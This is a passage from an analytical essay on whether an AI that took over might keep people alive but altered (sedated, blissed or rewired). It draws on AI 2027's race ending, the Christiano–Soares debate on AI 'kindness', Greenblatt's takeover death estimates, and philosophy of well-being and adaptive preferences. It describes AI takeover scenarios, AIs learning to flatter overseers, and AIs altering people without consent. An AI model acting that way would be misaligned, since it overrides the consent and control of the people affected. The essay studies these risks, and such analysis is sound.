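People might also reach an altered state by agreeing to every step. A woman asks the AI to make her less anxious. Without anxiety, she sees little point in guilt and asks the AI to remove that too. Then grief seems pointless. She approves of each change when it happens but ends up close to the sedation case, which she would have refused if offered it at the start. Soares expects something of this kind to be a more common failure than help that people openly resist, because human preferences are not very consistent and few AIs would check where the series was leading.

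Yudkowsky and Soares write of the readings they list, "These are, of course, examples. They aren't predictions." They expect reality never to start down this path, and to take a much weirder route if it does.

### Creatures made to approve

An AI might also care about something people do, such as approving of its work. In the race ending of *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves sit in offices and approve of what the AI does.

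The scenario's fictional AIs learn their drives in training. An early model, Agent-3, is strongly biased towards doing things that look good to its human overseers. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that impressing and flattering people could begin as a means of completing tasks and become a goal in itself. Its successor, Agent-4, mainly wants to do research, so it cares about writing code that works, using computing power well and gaining knowledge. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then makes a deal with a Chinese AI, and the two produce a joint successor, Consensus-1.

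In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills most of humanity within hours, using biological weapons that have already spread undetected. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival. By 2035, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth, and the creatures approve of the results.

*AI 2027* does not explain how Agent-4 acquired the drives that this approval satisfies, but years of training to please overseers would be a natural source. Real overseers satisfy such a drive poorly because they find fault, lose interest and aren't always available. An AI that valued approval for its own sake could get it much more reliably from creatures it had designed to give it.

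But the creatures are replacements for people, not survivors, and the text never describes them as descendants of anyone alive in 2030. One reader asked why an AI with a liking for something human-shaped would kill everyone and build imitations instead of just taking away people's power. One author replied that the ending shows a grim case in which other goals override any concern for living humans. The authors also thought it "quite plausible" that such an AI would care enough, and in the right ways, to keep almost everyone alive. People might then have decent but very strange and powerless lives, and the story would be much the same until the ending.

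MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes the race ending as the only realistic path in the scenario, because the other ending relies on what MIRI's reviewer considers wildly optimistic miracles. This is a judgement about whether humans would keep control, and it gives no particular reason to expect the creatures that appear in the race ending.

### Near misses that cause suffering

Some near misses would leave people miserable instead of content. On his website *Reducing Suffering*, Brian Tomasik describes a toy case called SignFlip, in which an AI represents human values perfectly but a stray error puts a minus sign in front of them, so it works to bring about whatever people would most hate. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, since engineers can guard against such errors. In his milder case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea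 of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures live with severe depression or anxiety. An AI that edited human brains could make the same mistake, for instance by confusing wanting with liking.

An AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to make minds like ours, and a perfectly aligned one would make them properly. Tomasik therefore thinks the risk from near misses, meaning AIs that are almost aligned, is highest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment research, so more research could raise or lower it. He is not sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than AIs with no interest in humans, because an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would have no reason to avoid simulating creatures in agony if the simulations were useful.

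### Whether slight kindness would protect people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, disputed that an AI's concern for people would go wrong so easily in a 2023 online exchange with Soares. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and objected to Soares and Yudkowsky treating death as nearly certain.

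Christiano's main example is how people feel about cows. He thinks we like how cows look but also care, a little, about actual cows getting what they want. If we cared only about their looks, we might be happier with objects that looked even more like ideal cows. Instead, we try to understand cows' preferences and avoid doing things to them that they would find crazy or perverse if they understood. He calls this "kindness", in the narrow sense of giving some weight to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. People will kill a cow when doing so serves another purpose, but he believes humanity would willingly spend far more than a millionth of its resources on weak agents.

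A powerful AI would need much less kindness than that. Even a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach might be enough to give existing people a good life. Christiano gives several reasons to think that this much is fairly likely:

- Humans are the only minds of this general kind that we have been able to observe, and they have at least a million times more kindness than Soares and Yudkowsky expect of AIs.
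- If an AI's preferences are a messy collection with many parts, there are many chances for at least one small part to be kind.
- Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for treating people well.
- Such a small amount of kindness costs an AI almost nothing, so training has little reason to remove it.

Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that made us kind, such as living among relatives and needing to trade favours, and concluded that AIs would be very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and a different sort of mind would probably have causes of its own. The one counterargument he found compelling is that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training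 AIs as the AIs become clever. But he thinks this matters only if kindness is a handicap in training.

Soares calls the same thing "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other connotations. He agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he objects that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" is underdefined, and that most ways of filling in the details go badly.

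Soares also doubts that humans have the trait Christiano describes. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would also teach it about friendship rather than just give it what it wanted. Similarly, an AI might decline to spend even a trillionth of its resources on people as they are if it could use those resources for something it considered better.

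Christiano replied that if an ordinary kind person found that the creatures hated the proposed help, they would try something else. Some utilitarians might press on, but he considers that unusual. He imagines a member of a weaker species predicting, before humans arrive, that the humans will remake its society in a way as bad as murder, and he thinks this prediction would be wrong. A person can see that the creatures object without having a complete theory of what they would want on reflection.

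Carlsmith's distinction between niceness and "meddling preferences" helps clarify this disagreement. He describes niceness as direct responsiveness to other people's preferences, so that the fact that someone does not want to die is itself a reason not to kill them. Meddling preferences concern what other people do within their own sphere. He imagines a law-abiding group who spend their money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of them in their gardens. Their neighbours might think this a waste, but a liberal society lets them do it. The four mechanisms above all give an AI meddling preferences about human minds, and pseudokindness protects people only if it restrains those preferences.

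Carlsmith does not argue that AIs will be nice, and he accepts that even liberals interfere in some cases, such as when parents abuse their children at home. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans decide to intervene against aliens who eat their own conscious children. A more advanced species, the Super Happy People, are equally horrified that humans let their children feel pain, and they propose to alter humans so that they no longer feel it. Both the humans and the Super Happy People think they are preventing harm. An AI that respected people's choices except to prevent harm could still alter them a great deal if it defined harm broadly enough.

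Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, raised a different doubt. He thinks an AI might start with something like human kindness and lose it by reflecting on it. It might conclude that being kind to the people who happen to be alive is arbitrary, and transfer its concern to some idealised version of a human. He compares this to how people stopped worrying about what sky gods wanted without feeling they had become less caring. Another participant replied that an AI that cared about people would see this danger and avoid reflecting in a way that led to a result it found horrifying.

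Soares initially guessed that there were so many possible versions of pseudokindness that people would simply end up dead, rather than survive in a warped, unrecognisable state. Christiano argued that people might be left in peace, and his argument made Soares think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers". Soares gave this a probability of at least one in a thousand.

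### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the expected death toll would be about 50% of the people then alive, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes containing these estimates low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He reaches these totals by considering three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
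|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion, for example if the AIs boil the oceans | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not already caused extinction | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of the expected share of people who die. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 26 points and brings the total to about half.

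Most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from how little the AIs would give up by keeping people alive. Putting everyone in shelters during an industrial boom would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would be at least slightly motivated to do this. He gives a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs care slightly and that this saves people from the industrial boom.

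But he doesn't expect an AI's slight concern for people to protect them much if the AI also actively wants something done to them. This category includes the involuntary rewiring that he counts as death, and he gives the category as a whole a low probability. Training makes humans very salient to an AI, so it might well pick up preferences about them, but he suspects that most AIs would, on reflection, end up with preferences about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

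The 8% is therefore not an estimate of altered survival. It includes cases where an AI simply wants to kill people, and it leaves out changes that fall short of Greenblatt's definition of death, so a mildly sedated population might count as survivors.

Critics have mostly attacked the inference that an AI with slight concern for humans would give them a small share of its resources. In a comment beneath Greenblatt's notes, one critic imagines valuing a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. Someone with those values would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless they also wanted variety. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having humans might give every planet to something it liked more. Greenblatt answers that by slight concern he means a willingness to spend a small share of one's wealth, however large that wealth is. He says that people often care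 in this way, and that few would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

The same critic adds that if small motivations affect what AIs do, small and strange ones will too. An AI might want to use the Earth to cure cancer, to maximise obedience to the law, or to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. A former assistant could plausibly want the last of these, and it would be easiest to arrange with people who could never quite manage by themselves. Soares made a similar objection to Greenblatt. He expects an AI's other preferences to distort any weak preference it has about humans, and doubts that existing people would be the best way to satisfy the distorted preference.

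Greenblatt later became a little less optimistic. He estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, and raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to about 35%. He gives more weight to trade, in which someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might pay the AIs to keep humans alive. A buyer who cared about our wishes would want us unaltered, but one who was only curious might be satisfied with copies in storage.

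### Between replacement and respect

For altered people to survive, an AI has to care about them enough to keep them but not enough to respect their wishes. It may help to write the choice as a sum. Let *k* be the value that the AI places on these particular people continuing to exist, *r* the value it places on respecting their present wishes, and *e* the amount by which altered people would suit its other preferences better. Let *c* be the cost of keeping people, and *p* the value, after costs, of replacing them with purpose-built beings. Assume also that the AI regards altered people as the same people. Its options are then worth:

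- *k* + *r* − *c* if it leaves people as they are
- *k* + *e* − *c* if it alters them
- *p* if it replaces them
- 0 if it gets rid of them and makes nothing in their place

The AI alters people only if *e* is greater than *r*, and if *k* + *e* − *c* is greater than both *p* and zero. For example, when *k* is 3, *r* is 1, *e* is 2, *c* is 1 and *p* is 3, altering people is worth 4 to the AI, while leaving them alone and replacing them are each worth 3. If *r* rises to 3, the AI leaves them alone. If *r* stays at 1 but *k* falls to 1, the AI replaces them. These numbers are arbitrary, but a high enough *r* or a low enough *k* will always prevent altered survival.

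If Greenblatt is right about how few resources it takes to keep people alive, *c* is close to zero for a patient AI, so even slight concern for people could make keeping them better than having nobody. It is much harder for keeping people to be better than replacing them with purpose-built beings. An AI that cares only about having something human-like has a *k* of zero, and it can usually do better by designing beings from scratch than by repairing eight billion existing ones. The AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* is like this. So people would survive in altered form only if the AI were attached to them as individuals and would not accept better-made substitutes.

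Christiano's argument suggests that such an AI would often leave people alone. An AI that learned attachment to individuals from human examples probably learned some respect for their wishes too, so *k* and *r* would tend to rise together. Soares's argument suggests that *e* and *p* would usually be large, because many possible beings would suit an AI's other preferences better than we do. If both are right, most AIs would either spare people or replace them, and relatively few would alter them.

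Yet people often alter pets they love. A woman who loves her dog will pay a large vet's bill to save its life, and would be insulted by an offer to swap it for a better-behaved one. She may still have it neutered, partly for its own good and partly to make it easier to live with. But the dog can't tell her what it thinks of the operation, whereas Christiano's argument is about creatures that can explain their objections.

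The range of AIs that would alter people also depends on whether *r* measures people's wishes before or after the alteration. If the AI counts the wishes people will have afterwards, and designs the alteration so that they will approve of it, altering them is worth *k* + *r* + *e* − *c*. This is more than leaving them alone is worth whenever *e* is above zero, so an AI could care a great deal about individuals and their wishes and still alter all of them. The final-reward objective has the same flaw, because it ignores the objections people had before they changed.

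## Whether engineered bliss is good for the person

In the bliss case, an AI gives people more pleasure than anyone has ever felt. If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, the AI has benefited them enormously, whatever they wanted beforehand. Most people find this hard to believe, and many philosophers think Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine thought experiment refutes it. But the thought experiment is weaker than its reputation suggests, and it only loosely resembles the bliss case.

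### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could stimulate their brains to give them any experience they liked. A woman in the machine would believe she was really writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would pick her experiences from a large library, two years at a time. Nobody would need her to stay outside, because everyone else could plug in too.

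Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty, which is why he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines us to a world made by people, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined other machines to fix these faults, such as a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever effects we would have had. He thought we would still object, because such machines would be living our lives for us.

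His target was hedonism, along with any other theory on which only a person's mental states affect how well off they are. The argument has four steps:

1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for a person than ordinary life, because it feels better.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even if they set aside their duties to others and any worry that the machine might break.
3. The best explanation is that something besides how life feels, such as contact with reality, is good for people in itself.
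4. So hedonism is probably false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents this version of the argument as better than one that infers what is valuable directly from what most people value. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that a hermit who doesn't value it is wrong.

In 1989 Nozick added that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. On his view, a person who lost that contact would lose something good even if an AI had removed the desire for it.

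### How many people refuse

Since 2010 several philosophers have asked people, mostly students or paid online respondents, what they would do in versions of Nozick's experience machine scenario. Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Dan Weijers tried to write a version that avoided bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and Rowland revised it in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). Weijers tested how much friends and family matter in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give professional philosophers' answers from 2020.

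| Survey | People asked | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Nozick's machine or real life | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Staying in the machine or returning to real life in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Staying in the machine or returning to real life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
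| Weijers, 2013 | 82 students | For a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine: a much more enjoyable life there or real life | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 people online | For the same stranger: two equally happy lives, one in the machine and one real | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 people in the US | A clearer version of Nozick's machine or real life | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 people in the US | The same, after all their family and friends have plugged in | 68% |
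| PhilPapers, 2020 | 1,642 philosophers | Whether they would enter | 13% |

Another 77% of the philosophers would not enter, and the rest gave other answers. On a separate question about well-being, 13% accepted or leaned towards hedonism or a similar view, 19% towards desire theories and 53% towards objective lists.

The survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, explain in *Editors' thoughts* that they asked "Would you enter?" rather than whether entering would be rational, and left readers to fill in the details. So a philosopher could answer no because she would not leave her children, even if she thought the machine would be best for her. Philosophers also seem no better than others at sticking to the thought experiment as described. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or embellished part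 of the scenario, compared with 39% of other people.

### Whether people just prefer what they have

De Brigard attributes Nozick's result to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. People who think they are in reality want to stay there, and many who imagine being in a machine want to stay in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still takes this view, and adds that people may be averse to risk and that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

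The reversed cases only partly support him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose to leave the machine but doesn't mention that they would have left it for prison. The Monaco version is fairer, and half the students stayed, far more than the 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine. However, some of those who left may have done so for the money. De Brigard also tried a version in which the students were told only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% stayed. Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied group from two countries, and 71% stayed.

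But reversing the scenario only makes the machine the status quo, as Rowland points out, so status quo bias remains. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know, and people might stay for that reason. When Weijers told participants they would have no further contact with family and friends either way, acceptance of the machine rose from 42% to 68%. About a third still chose reality, though it would be lonelier and less enjoyable.

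Weijers's scenario about a stranger, Boris, gives a better estimate of the bias. Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half outside, so neither option is the status quo. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's version, and Weijers used intermediate versions to break down the increase. Making the scenario clearer and less alarming added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's life added 12. If choosing for someone else also weakens status quo bias, as Weijers intended, the bias might account for 24 of the 40 points. Even in this scenario, 45% of the students wanted Boris to choose reality, where he would enjoy himself much less.

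When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious mistake that they could not answer that the lives were equally good, but Rowland also asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better criticism is that choosing the real life meant giving up no happiness, so even someone 95% sure of hedonism should pick it in case reality matters.

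Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good for us but that a large enough difference in pleasure can outweigh it. This would explain why De Brigard's students were so much readier to leave the simulation for a life in Monaco than for one in prison. This view conflicts with hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for us. It also gives some support to the case for engineered bliss, since the AI offers a very large amount of pleasure.

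### Pleasure with nothing else

Nozick's experience machine would give a woman the experience of writing a novel or being loved, whereas engineered bliss gives her only contentment. But she need not believe anything false in the bliss case, so Nozick's objection to living in a delusion does not apply. His objection that a person in the machine has no character applies more strongly to her, because someone in the machine could at least think about real philosophy or work out a real proof.

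In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) argues that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers much more than pleasure. She described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that supplies a constant, heroin-like high but no virtual world, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 5.3% said yes. No other survey comes as close to the bliss case, but Inglis asked about everyone's future, so some participants may have judged whether it was morally right rather than whether it would be good for them.

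In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but does not change how they perceive the world. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Someone who takes the pill can still go to work and see friends, although their feelings no longer fit what happens to them. The pill resembles the "pleasure gloss" that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an AI adding to every sensation. The two surveys had different participants and questions, but the gap between 53% and 5% suggests that many people object less to artificial pleasure than to a life that contains nothing else.

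### In defence of bliss

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases hedonism on the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. The woman in the bliss case may have lost her garden, her friends and her unfinished novel, but she never feels the loss, so even if she is worse off, it never feels worse to be her.

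Opponents deny the requirement. Nozick imagined a man who takes pride in his art and his family, and never finds out that the critics laugh at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few people would call this a wonderful life, or want it for their own children.

Hedonists answer that such reactions are about something other than the man's welfare. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that when two lives feel identical, we prefer the real one partly because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person living it. People do find it hard to separate moral value from welfare. One philosopher in Löhr's study refused the machine, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question was only about the chooser's own good.

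Disgust may also influence people's answers. A constant heroin-like high makes people think of addicts and starving rats, although the AI would keep its survivors fed and clean. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, offers an evolutionary explanation in his essay *Wirehead Hedonism*. Pleasure about nothing in particular would not have helped our genes spread, so natural selection attached our feelings to what we perceive and think about. On this account, we recoil from pleasure that isn't about anything because we evolved this way.

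Natural selection shaped our disgust at engineered bliss, which makes that disgust poor evidence against bliss. But selection also made pleasure attractive, because pursuing it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A hedonist who distrusts our attachment to reality on evolutionary grounds therefore needs some reason to trust our attachment to pleasure. The usual reason is that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good, which may be true but doesn't show that pleasure is the only good.

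Some recent forms of hedonism are less favourable to the bliss case. Bramble argues that a pleasure that only repeats earlier ones adds nothing to how well a life goes. If so, unvarying bliss would do the woman a great deal of good at first and none after that. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, defends the view that happiness consists only of enjoyable experiences, but thinks the view needs amending to be equally plausible as a theory of well-being. Fred Feldman has proposed a hedonism in which pleasure taken in something false counts for less. This lowers the value of life in Nozick's machine but not in the bliss case, where nobody is deceived.

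All these defences assume that the AI has produced liking and not just wanting, which is worth nothing to a hedonist.

### Bliss that leaves people able to think

Pearce does not want people to feel the same bliss all the time. In an interview with What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?, he recalls learning about the brain's pleasure centres as a teenager and being disappointed that nobody shared his enthusiasm for perpetual wirehead bliss. He came to think that people would also have to stay sensitive to information.

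Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, argues that constant stimulation is incompatible with intelligence and critical insight because it is uniformly rewarding. If a man feels equally good whatever happens, his feelings can't guide him towards one thing and away from another. Pearce would instead raise the whole range of feeling. If the man's feelings now run from −10 to 10, with a burnt hand at −6 and a friend's visit at 5, adding 30 to everything would put the burn at 24 and the visit at 35. He would be happier with a burnt hand than he used to be at his happiest, but he would still have a reason to avoid burns and see his friend.

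Pearce describes a life animated by "gradients" of bliss, and he thinks that, intuitively, it would preserve most of a person's values, memories and preferences. Nobody knows whether a drop from superb to merely wonderful would motivate people the way pain does. Jo Cameron, who hardly ever felt pain, did not always notice her burns right away.

Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who studies consciousness and draws on Pearce's work, has a more detailed plan. *Wireheading Done Right* distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Stimulants and eager anticipation produce the "fast" kind, while opioids, massage and hugs produce the "slow" kind. "Spiritual" euphoria concerns a person's view of life as a whole, and people seek it through meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs.

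Gómez Emilsson expects anyone who maximises only one kind of euphoria to get stuck. Fast euphoria, for example, strengthens whatever a person is doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours. He would rewire the brain so that each kind temporarily weakened itself and made the next kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, work with zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon and relax blissfully at night. They always feel good without feeling compelled to stay in one state.

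He lists seven traits that such people should have, including a reasonably accurate picture of their surroundings, the ability to escape mental loops, and protection against mind control. Survivors whom an AI had rewired without their consent would lack protection against mind control from the start.

Both writers also give practical reasons for keeping blissful people capable. Pearce thinks adaptive well-being would let our descendants look after the universe. Gómez Emilsson fears "pure replicators", beings who don't care how they or others feel and would outcompete anyone too happy to work. Neither reason applies if an AI does all the work and has no rivals.

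Pearce says that even strict classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, must aim for gradients of bliss "for the foreseeable future". In the long run, he thinks they are committed to converting all the matter they can reach into "utilitronium", a uniform substance optimised for raw bliss. A powerful AI with a purely hedonistic goal would have no need to wait. It would give people gradients only if these felt better than uniform bliss, because a strict hedonist values thought and action only for the pleasure they bring.

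### Calm is not pleasure

In the sedation case, the AI dulls a man's fear, anger and ambition without giving him any new pleasure. To a hedonist, relieving his distress removes something bad from his life but adds nothing good.

Suppose a survivor's year contains 60 units of pleasure and 40 of distress, a balance of 20. If the AI removes the distress and leaves the pleasure alone, his balance rises to 60, and a hedonist should approve. But if the treatment also cuts his pleasure to 15, his balance falls to 15, and a hedonist should conclude that he is worse off than before, even though he is never unhappy.

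It is hard to say whether removing a man's unpleasant emotions would also dull his pleasant ones. Gómez Emilsson says that prolonged use of antidepressants that protect people from low moods often leaves them unable to enjoy much. A man who loses his ambition and fear also loses the thrill of getting ahead and the feeling of relief. But S.M., a patient without working amygdalae, could still feel curious and excited, so losing one unpleasant emotion need not flatten all the pleasant ones. Even if the man's pleasure survives intact, a hedonist can object that an AI able to sedate him could have made him much happier.

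Epicurus held that complete freedom from pain and anxiety is the greatest pleasure, so for him a thoroughly sedated life would be close to the best possible. Bentham and most later hedonists, however, treat pleasure as more than the absence of pain.

Negative utilitarians need not favour sedation, even though they give the relief of suffering priority over any amount of bliss. Their theory is about what we ought to do, not what makes a life go well. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that Pearce describes himself as a negative utilitarian, yet *Wirehead Hedonism* is scathing about soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and about the static, loveless society it supports. Pearce explains in an interview on his site HedWeb that negative utilitarians want to eliminate even "the faintest twinge of regret" that life might not be everything one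 dreams of. By that standard, sedation would be inadequate if it left a person with any such regret.

### Bliss and sedation under each theory

According to simple hedonism, the woman in the bliss case has the best life anyone has ever had, and the sedated man is modestly better or worse off, depending on whether his pleasure increases or decreases.

According to desire theories, whether bliss is good for a person depends on what that person wants. If the woman wanted to finish her novel and watch her grandchildren grow up, bliss frustrates both desires. But some people would choose permanent bliss, and a desire theorist has to accept that it would be good for them. The sedated man keeps many of his old desires, such as seeing his children, and can still satisfy them. He loses what his ambition would have brought him, such as the business he had hoped to start. These judgements count only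 the desires people had before the AI altered them, and may change if the new desires count too.

On an objective-list theory, the woman has pleasure and almost none of the other goods. Her life might still be good for her, because enough of one good might outweigh the loss of all the others. Nozick similarly thought that most of us would give up some happiness to have a life that improves over time, but that we might choose a declining life if it contained vastly more happiness. To condemn the bliss case however intense the pleasure, an objective-list theorist has to limit how much pleasure alone can add to a life. One way to do this is Parfit's suggestion that perhaps neither pleasure nor the other goods on the list are worth much separately, and what is good for people is to enjoy things that are worth enjoying. The woman's pleasure would then count for little, because she isn't enjoying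 anything worth enjoying.

The sedated man still has his family, his knowledge and his cooking, and he can enjoy them. He has lost some achievements and some emotions that fit the facts, which Nozick also thought valuable. If his wife died, for example, he might go on making dinner, untroubled. These are losses on most objective lists, but much smaller than the woman's. An objective-list theorist will therefore usually prefer sedation to bliss, while a simple hedonist will have the opposite preference.

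## Whether new preferences can justify the change that produced them

The doctor in the changed-values case used to look for a cure for a disease and now arranges coloured tiles. If an old colleague asked her whether she would like her former interests back, she would sincerely say no.

An altered survivor's approval of the change might be evidence that it was good for her, just as a patient's report is evidence that a treatment worked. Or her approval might be part of what makes her life good, as a desire theory suggests, since she now gets everything she wants.

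The doctor's approval of the change is almost worthless as evidence that it was good for her. What someone says supports a claim only if they would be less likely to say it if the claim were false. Suppose a man takes up running, and there is a 90% chance that he will say he is glad if it is good for him and a 30% chance if it is not. An observer who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 75% sure that running is good for him once he says he is glad. But if an AI installs approval along with the new preferences, the doctor will approve whether or not the change was good for her. An observer who gave the change a 10% chance of being good before she spoke should still give it 10% afterwards.

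So her approval can justify the change only by making her life better, not by showing that it is better. Whether it can make her life better depends on whether satisfying a preference benefits a person regardless of how she came to have it.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers have long discussed a milder form of this problem, in which hardship changes what people want. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1983) asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet a utilitarian who counted only wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. Elster calls wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences.

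People also lower their aspirations on purpose, and Elster does not object to that. A violinist who injures her hand might train herself to love teaching. Elster calls this character planning, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never finds a principled way to distinguish it from sour grapes. Colburn suggests that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that would stop being the explanation if the fox knew about it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour. The violinist's preference has no covert explanation, since she knows why she took up teaching.

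The doctor fits neither description. The AI did not take her laboratory away and wait for her to adapt. It could leave the laboratory open, since she no longer wants to go in. It also doesn't have to hide anything, because the rewiring works whether or not she knows about it. She might know which connections in her brain it changed and want the tiles just as much. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for people to decide for themselves what is valuable, not that it is sufficient, so he could still object to the operation, but he would need a further reason. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) distinguishes the two by their results, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, but a careful AI could make the doctor's preferences more coherent than they had ever been.

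The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum took up adaptive preferences in their work on poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Sen rejects happiness and satisfied desire as measures of well-being because a hungry, sick and homeless person can score well on both after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Altered survivors would be neither hungry nor sick, so Sen's argument applies to them only if they lack something else that matters. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. She calls a preference adaptive when someone does not want an item on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their desires. Surgery without consent is plainly oppressive, so Nussbaum's account covers the doctor as long as the surgery has made the doctor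 stop wanting something on the list.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women in poor countries, rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational or unconscious. Her 2011 book sets three conditions for an adaptive preference. It must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, and the person must have formed it in conditions that did not favour flourishing. She words the third condition in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for altered people. One version, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes, requires us to believe that people might give up the preference if they examined it and lived in better conditions. The other, which LibreTexts quotes, requires us to believe that they would not have formed it in good conditions.

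The doctor meets the second version, because nobody would have come to live for coloured tiles without the operation. She may fail the first. If the AI has fixed her new preference so firmly that no argument or change of scene could shift it, the preference does not count as adaptive, and a more thorough alteration only makes this clearer. Khader's other conditions are also hard to apply here. Khader keeps her standard of basic flourishing vague and minimal so that outsiders cannot use it to condemn unfamiliar ways of life, and a healthy woman who spends her days on an absorbing hobby among friends may well meet it.

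Khader also warns that outsiders see adaptive preferences where there are none. In one of her examples, a woman who does not want to risk HIV still has unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose her income and safety if she refused. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) also disputes the claim that women in poor countries have come to prefer their deprivation, and argues that this criticism of utilitarianism rests on a mistaken idea of what a preference is. There is still little evidence on how common adaptation is. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's finding that past deprivation strongly influenced which British sixteen-year-olds chose to stay in education, but also David Clark's judgement that studies in developing countries give the idea only limited support.

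If Khader's cautions are right, many people who seem to have adapted still want something better and would take it if offered. The doctor would not take it, which makes her a harder case for desire theories than the real people who inspired the debate.

### Parfit's addictive drug

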